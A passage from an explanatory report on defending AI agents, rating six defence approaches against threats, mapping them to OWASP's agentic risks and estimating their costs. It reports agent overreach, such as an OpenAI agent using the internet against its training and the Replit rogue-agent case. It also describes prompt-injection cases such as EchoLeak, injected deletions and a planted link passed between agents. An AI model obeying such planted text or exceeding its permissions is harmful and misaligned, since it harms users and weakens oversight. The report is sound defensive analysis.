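| Planted instructions | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Reveals |
| Poisoned tools or skills | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Reveals |
| Stolen credentials | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Prevents | Reveals |
| Malicious user | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Reveals |
| Overreaching agent | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Reveals |
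| False or leaked text | Limits | Limits | Limits (leaks only) | Does not address | Limits (leaks only) | Reveals |

**Planted instructions.** The rating for fixed rules is disputable because two such rules failed in EchoLeak. The rating assumes the rules cover every way out of the system and the labels on data are right, as they were when FIDES stopped every attack in its test. It applies to unauthorised actions, not to false details in an authorised one. Identity and the sandbox get lower ratings because an attacker can misuse any permission or connection the task needs.

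**Poisoned tools or skills.** Training gets "limits" because a model may refuse a plainly harmful order wherever it comes from. It could arguably get "does not address", since the tests described earlier mostly involved text planted in tool results, not instructions the user had chosen to install. Fixed rules and sandboxes would rate higher if every tool ran locally, but they can't control what the publisher of a remote tool does with the data it receives.

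**Stolen credentials.** Rules, checkers and training can each stop an agent from giving away its key. The table counts this as protection against planted instructions or overreach rather than stolen credentials, because none of these defences can stop a thief who already has the key. A sandbox can help before a theft by giving the agent a placeholder instead of the real credential. The "Prevents" rating for identity applies only when the service requires proof that the caller holds the right key, and it assumes that the issuer's signing key is safe.

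**Malicious user.** Identity controls prevent the narrow form of this threat, in which a user gains extra power through the agent, by limiting the agent to what that user may do. Fixed rules get a "limits" rating because CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's own request as trusted, so the operator needs separate rules for what users may ask. A checker that only compares actions with the user's wishes also trusts the user, so it won't help. Training can make the model put the operator's instructions above the user's, but not reliably. A sandbox can protect the host and other users' files.

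**Overreaching agent.** A list of permitted tools restrains an overreaching agent, but the agent can still misuse a permitted tool. Labels add little if the agent has read only trusted data. A sandbox with no outside connection would come close to a "prevents" rating for harm to outsiders, but most useful agents need some connection. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, the agent used the internet even though its training penalised this, which is a reason not to rate training higher. Checkers such as auto mode's classifier target overreach directly but still miss some of it.

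**False or leaked text.** Fixed rules and identity controls can keep a confidential document out of the prompt so that the system can't reveal it, but they can't detect false statements. Training and checkers can reduce both leaks and false statements. A sandbox doesn't help, because the system only produces text for a person to read.

**Monitoring.** A monitor that blocks an action in time could be rated "limits", but it would then be doing the job of a checker or a rule. A rating of "reveals" doesn't mean that monitoring finds a problem quickly. OpenAI, for example, was slow to find the Medicare breach.

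### How OWASP assigns defences to risks

OWASP is a community organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In December 2025, it released a list of ten risks for AI agents, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links many of the risks to real cases, placing EchoLeak under "Agent Goal Hijack" and the Replit case under "Rogue Agents".

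LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* turns the list into 41 specific controls. The next table matches the six threats to their closest entries.

| Threat | Closest OWASP risk | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Agent Goal Hijack | Treat all text as untrusted; lock the system prompt; confirm changes of goal; watch for unusual behaviour |
| Poisoned tools or skills | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Sign and list components; fix their versions; be able to disable them quickly |
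| Stolen credentials | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Issue short-lived credentials for each task; recheck permissions; report unexpected gains in access |
| Malicious user | No separate entry; parts of Goal Hijack and Identity and Privilege Abuse | Controls for those two risks |
| Overreaching agent | Rogue Agents; Tool Misuse and Exploitation | For tool misuse: narrow permissions, human approval, sandboxes and logs |
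| False or leaked text | No entry on this list | OWASP's separate list for language-model applications covers misinformation and disclosure |

OWASP's other risks mostly describe how harm spreads or what form it takes. Memory poisoning, for example, often begins with planted instructions, which the agent stores and may act on weeks later. "Cascading Failures" covers one agent's mistake spreading to others. A builder who uses only the six threats could miss these delayed and indirect effects.

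Like the coverage table, OWASP's approach matches most risks with several defences. For EchoLeak, Sotiropoulos recommends least privilege, content checks, monitoring and separation of duties. But this list doesn't show which controls would have prevented the leak and which would only have detected it.

OWASP is stronger on the supply of tools, adding controls that the six approaches leave out. Pinning a component to one version stops a publisher from quietly replacing a safe tool with a harmful one. Ox's figures suggest two limits. If the first version is already malicious, pinning keeps it in place. And if the tool runs on the publisher's machines, the publisher can change it without the user installing anything.

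OWASP also recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. The principle covers how much an agent may decide alone as well as what it can reach. For example, an assistant that stops after saving a draft has less agency than one that chooses when to send it.

A control on a list may also be weak or unavailable in practice. One of LatticeFlow AI's tests for goal hijacking checks whether the system prompt tells the agent to distrust the text it reads. An agent can pass that test and still obey an instruction planted in that text. Another test checks whether the builder has added screening for tool results. LatticeFlow AI says agents on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, always fail this test because the service doesn't support such screening.

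### What remains when all six are in place

Some harmful actions look exactly like permitted ones. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests to "clean old items". An attacker's text leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them and sends out a summary with the tools it normally uses, and each step is within policy. A limit on the number of deletions could reduce the damage, but someone would have to know a reasonable number. An agent that misunderstands an innocent request could make the same deletions.

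A user can also misuse their own rights. An employee who is allowed to export the customer list can ask an agent to do it the day before joining a competitor. Both the employee and the agent have permission, and the request really comes from the employee. Monitoring might flag the export as unusual, but there is no clear reason for the agent's defences to block it.

Harmful advice is another gap, because a person takes the final action. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, false information in an assistant's memory leads it to report that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. For high-impact decisions, LatticeFlow AI's controls call for a plain-language risk summary that the model didn't write. This removes one source of persuasion, but the summary can still be wrong if it relies on false information.

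The six approaches also depend on whoever runs the agent. A hospital or public agency can't retrain or sandbox an agent that someone else runs, so the organization has to secure its own systems, control who can use them and watch its own logs.

A false account number from a new supplier could also get past all six defences. A monitor has no past payments to compare it with. If a strict rule rejects the number, the user may confirm it by copying it from the email it came in.

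## What each approach costs

Each of the six approaches leaves some threats uncovered, so a builder may want several of them, and each one makes the agent more expensive to run. The costs take five forms, and different people bear them:

- Computation: the model developer pays to train a resistant model, and the application builder pays for any extra tokens or hardware each task needs.
- Delay: the user waits longer for a result.
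- Legitimate tasks lost: the user, or the company that runs the agent, has to finish the work by hand.
- Staff time: the builder sets up the defence, and the company's own staff maintain it.
- Interruptions: the user has to stop and answer approval requests.

A builder can often shift a cost to someone else. Approval prompts, for instance, use hardly any tokens but take up users' time.

### Tokens and delay

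*AttriGuard* (2026) compares the delays that eleven defences add on AgentDojo. The paper's own defence, also called AttriGuard, repeats each step of a task with the outside text reworded to sound less like an instruction, and blocks any tool call that the agent makes only with the original wording. The table gives the average seconds per task for some of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
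|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 10 | 13 |
| PromptArmor | A language model removes planted instructions | 21 | 18 |
| AttriGuard | Repeats each step | 32 | 41 |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan and data labels | 165 | 105 |

Every task in this test contained an attack, and the researchers had an interest in promoting their own defence. The figures are still useful for showing large differences between types of defence. A small classifier adds almost no time, a second language model adds seconds, and CaMeL adds minutes.

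The agent with PromptGuard ran slightly faster than the undefended one because discarding flagged text shortened the model's input. But with no attacker present, PromptGuard also reduced the share of tasks the Gemini agent completed from 57.6% to 40.2%. Meta's own test of PromptGuard 2 found a loss of less than one percentage point, so it makes sense for builders to measure the loss on their own agents.

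Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with Progent. The agent took only 79% of the usual time, mainly because Progent refused work early, and it completed fewer than 30% of the harmless tasks. A low delay or token count therefore means little unless the agent also finishes its work. In the same test, the agent took 311% of the usual time with Task Shield, which uses another language model to check whether the agent's actions serve the user's task.

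Tests on ordinary traffic give a better idea of everyday overhead, since most tasks contain no attack. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that also replays parts of a run. On harmless tasks, the defence raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Narrower defences can add far fewer tokens. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measured how many tokens four ways of protecting an agent's stored memories added to harmless conversations. Cleaning the text and checking its source added none, a model that looked for anomalies added 1.5%, and one that reordered the retrieved memories added 3.0%. All four together added 4.5%.

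The kind of token matters as well as the number. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that delay and energy use rise in proportion to output tokens. Checkers that answer only yes or no, like the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, should therefore be faster and use less energy than checkers that write out their reasoning every time.

### Five measurements of CaMeL's overhead

Estimates of CaMeL's token use differ widely. The first row of the next table gives the figures that Narisetty and colleagues attribute to CaMeL's developers. *AgentSys* (2026), which introduces another rival defence, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) report only total tokens.

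| Test | Tokens used, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, AgentDojo | 2.82× input, 2.73× output |
| *AttriGuard*, Llama 3.3 70B, under attack | 3.9× input, 6.9× output |
| *AttriGuard*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under attack | 10.6× input, 28× output |
| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o-mini | 7.4× total |
| Agents that control a screen | 1.88× total |

Part of the spread probably comes from differences between the models, since a model that writes faulty programs has to try again, and each retry uses tokens. The spread also depends on the baseline. An undefended agent that controls a screen already uses many tokens at every step, so CaMeL's plan adds relatively little.

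The design of a defence can affect token use more than its type does. In the screen-control test, FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. FIDES sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step, whereas CaMeL requests a plan once.

Measurements of Progent's token use also vary. Wang and colleagues measured 1.04 times the input tokens and 1.11 times the output tokens, but on *AgentSys*'s test, where Progent kept almost all of the agent's utility, it used 3.2 times the total tokens. Writing the policy by hand in advance avoids most of this overhead, because no model has to draft or update it.

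### The cost of a solved task

Suppose an agent uses 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens on a task, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. With the overhead that CaMeL's developers reported and its success rate on AgentDojo, the costs are as follows:

| | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 100,000 | 282,000 |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 27,300 |
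| Cost per attempt | $0.60 | $1.67 |
| Share of tasks solved | 84% | 77% |
| Cost per solved task | $0.71 | $2.17 |

CaMeL costs 2.8 times as much per attempt. It costs about three times as much per solved task, because the builder also pays for failed attempts.

The prices are realistic for late 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same prices for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from December. Both bills would halve at the $2 and $10 that TecAdmin lists for GPT-6.2 Sol, and would double with Claude Fable 5.2, which is priced at $8 and $40.

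The example assumes that CaMeL's overhead and success rate stay the same with a current model, and that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. With the overhead *AttriGuard* measured on Gemini, one attempt would cost about $9.85 instead of $1.67.

It also ignores caching, which lets a builder pay less for text the model has recently processed. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. If the undefended agent reused 80% of its input and stored the rest, its attempt would cost about $0.32. CaMeL would cost $0.87 if it could reuse the same share, but still $1.67 if it could reuse nothing. CaMeL could therefore cost anywhere from 2.8 to 5.3 times as much as the undefended agent.

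The choice of model can affect cost as much as the choice of defence. Journal du Net's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* compared models from the two companies on four business tasks and found that the cost of a task varied up to eightfold. Price per token was a poor guide to the total cost because some models use far more tokens than others.

### Legitimate tasks lost

The loss of seven percentage points in that example is at the low end of the published results for CaMeL. When *AgentSys* tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, the share of completed tasks fell from 63.5% to 30.0%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) used newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a main agent divides among four specialists. The loss with CaMeL averaged 21.6 points across five models, but 13.4 points with the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

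Better models therefore seem to reduce this cost, though they don't remove it. Most of the remaining failures came from CaMeL's fixed plan.

Builders can recover some lost tasks by making more attempts. On 60 screen-control tasks, CaMeL's first plan worked for 41.7%, while at least one of five plans worked for 65.0%. But five plans can cost up to five times as much, and a person or program has to pick out the one that worked.

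Training can also make a model less useful. *AttriGuard* reports that a small Llama model completed 35.3% of harmless tasks before security training, 23.5% after SecAlign's training and 17.7% after StruQ's. On a larger Llama model, a newer version of SecAlign raised the figure from 59.8% to 78.3%, largely because the model made fewer formatting mistakes in its tool calls. That gain may not carry over to models that already format their calls correctly.

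### Hardware and people's time

The cost comparisons in *AttriGuard* and *AgentSys* leave out sandboxes, identity systems and monitors. These defences use other resources, such as processor time and staff hours, which don't convert directly into tokens.

The delay a sandbox adds depends on how often it starts and what runs inside it. If a virtual machine takes one second to start, starting it once is barely noticeable in a ten-minute task, but starting a new one for each of 200 commands would add more than three minutes. A program that opens thousands of small files will slow down more than one that mostly does calculations, because the sandbox has to handle each request to open a file. Staff also have to maintain the list of permitted files and addresses, and any gap in it stops legitimate work.

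Identity systems need regular administration. *Runtime Security for AI Agents*, by He, Place and Ram, counts about 144 machine identities for each human user in a typical company, including service accounts and API keys as well as agents. At that ratio, a company of 1,000 people would have 144,000 identities, and checking each one for a minute would take 2,400 hours. This is an industry figure, since Kevin He is a cybersecurity investor and his co-authors have worked for security vendors. The paper also reports that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth, so many tools need changes before they can accept limited tokens.

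Monitoring probably costs less in storage than in people's time. At roughly four characters per token, the text of the 110,000-token example task takes up about 440 kilobytes, so a million such tasks would fill around 440 gigabytes. Checking the many false alarms from the detector in the earlier example would take about 841 hours per million actions. At $60 an hour, that is about $50,000, or 5 cents per action. A ten-action task would cost $0.50 to check, nearly as much as the undefended agent's tokens. If a second check reduced the alarms to 190, this would fall to about one cent per task, plus the cost of the second check.

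User approvals are expensive for the same reason. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 33 seconds to decide with the most effective prompt. At $60 an hour, each decision costs $0.55, so two approvals cost more than the $1.07 that CaMeL adds to a task. People with approval fatigue also provide less protection for the same money.

Set-up work costs less per task as the agent performs more tasks. If writing and testing a policy takes 40 hours at $60 an hour, it costs $2,400. That is $0.24 per task over 10,000 tasks, or about a quarter of a cent per task over a million.

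### When the extra cost is worth paying

A builder can compare the cost of a defence with the loss it is likely to prevent:

expected loss per task = chance of a successful attack × damage

The chance that a task leads to a successful attack is the share of tasks that contain hostile text multiplied by the share of those attacks that succeed. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and 10% of attacks succeed, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

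The next table applies this to two agents. The figures for damage, attack rate and the cost of finishing a task by hand are illustrative, and the table assumes that CaMeL would stop every attack. The cost of lost tasks is the seven-percentage-point drop in completed tasks multiplied by the cost of doing a task by hand. Doing a task by hand costs $2 for the travel booking and $5 for the payment.

| | Travel assistant | Payments agent |
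|---|---|---|
| Damage from one successful attack | $300 | $20,000 |
| Chance per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $0.03 | $2.00 |
| CaMeL's extra tokens | $1.07 | $1.07 |
| Lost tasks | $0.14 | $0.35 |
| Total cost of CaMeL | $1.21 | $1.42 |
| Chance at which CaMeL pays for itself | 1 in 250 | 1 in 14,000 |

On these figures, CaMeL is worth its cost for the payments agent but not for the travel assistant. The delay is also a bigger problem for the travel assistant, because a traveller may not want to wait several minutes for a list of hotels, while a company can run its payments overnight.

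CaMeL may no longer be worth its cost if a cheaper defence is already in place. Suppose the payments agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, and this rule cuts the chance of a successful attack to 1 in 100,000. The expected loss falls to $0.20, so CaMeL, at $1.42, would cost more than it could save. A builder should therefore start with the cheap defences and judge each expensive one by the risk that remains.

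A travel assistant that holds passport scans and can read the user's mailbox may also need more protection than the table suggests, because a theft could cost far more than one hotel booking. At $5,000 of damage, CaMeL would pay for itself at a chance of about 1 in 4,100.

Expected loss is a poor guide when one attack could ruin the company or harm thousands of customers at once. It is also hard to estimate, because few builders know how often their agent receives hostile text. The builder pays for CaMeL's tokens, but the traveller may bear the loss from an attack, so a builder who counts only their own costs will spend too little on protection.

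### Adding a defence to an existing agent

Defences differ in how much they change an existing agent. Of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' survey, 22 are external add-ons, eight change the structure of the prompt, four replace the model and seven require large changes to the agent.

Checkers are usually the easiest to add, since the harness only has to send them text and act on the answer. Among rule systems, FORGE checks actions against written policies and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, works without changes to the agent. Progent's proxy also works without changes, but CaMeL and FIDES require rebuilding the agent. Switching to a more resistant model may take only one settings change, but the builder then has to retest the whole agent.

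A builder who adopts CaMeL also has to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the model writes its program before it sees any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this a modest, one-time job, and it was necessary for reasonable results.

Systems with several agents need additional protection. In one test, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites, one of which contained a planted instruction to send out a malicious link. The main agent copied text from that site into its request to a messaging agent. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and added the malicious message to its plan. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass outside text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. On AssetOpsBench, the fix lowered utility by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points with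 the two strongest models.

A sandbox can surround an existing agent without changing its code, but the builder has to find every file and address the agent needs. Monitoring can start with existing logs, though blocking an action requires a connection to the harness. Identity controls often take the most coordination, because the agent, the company's authorisation server and every outside service have to support the same kind of token.

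### Costs side by side

The table lists each cost in its own unit and, where it gives no number, names the source of the cost. "Points" are percentage points of legitimate tasks, measured with no attacker present except for the lower CaMeL figure, which comes from a test under attack.

| Approach | Computation | Delay | Legitimate tasks lost | Staff time | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
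| Training | Developer's training run | No extra model calls | From 18 points lost to 18 gained | Retesting the agent with the new model | None |
| Checker model | Task Shield: 1.8× input tokens, 2.7× output | PromptGuard 2: 19–92 ms per 512 tokens (Meta's figures); PromptArmor: 3–10 s per task | PromptGuard: under 1 to 17 points | Tuning thresholds and instructions | Blocked actions that the harness refers to the user |
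| Fixed rules | CaMeL: 2.82× input and 2.73× output in its developers' test; Progent: up to 3.2× total | CaMeL: 91–154 s per task, under attack | CaMeL: 7–34 points on AgentDojo | Writing policies; describing tool results | Requests to change the policy |
| Sandbox | Processor time and memory | Start-up; slower file and network access | Tasks that need a blocked file or address | Maintaining the permitted list | Requests for new addresses |
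| Identity | Issuing and checking tokens | A request for each new token | Tasks outside the token's scope | About 144 machine identities per employee (industry figure) | Sign-ins and confirmations |
| Monitoring | About 440 GB of text per million example tasks (estimate) | None, unless the monitor blocks actions | Runs that false alarms suspend | 841 hours per million actions (illustrative) | Questions from investigators |
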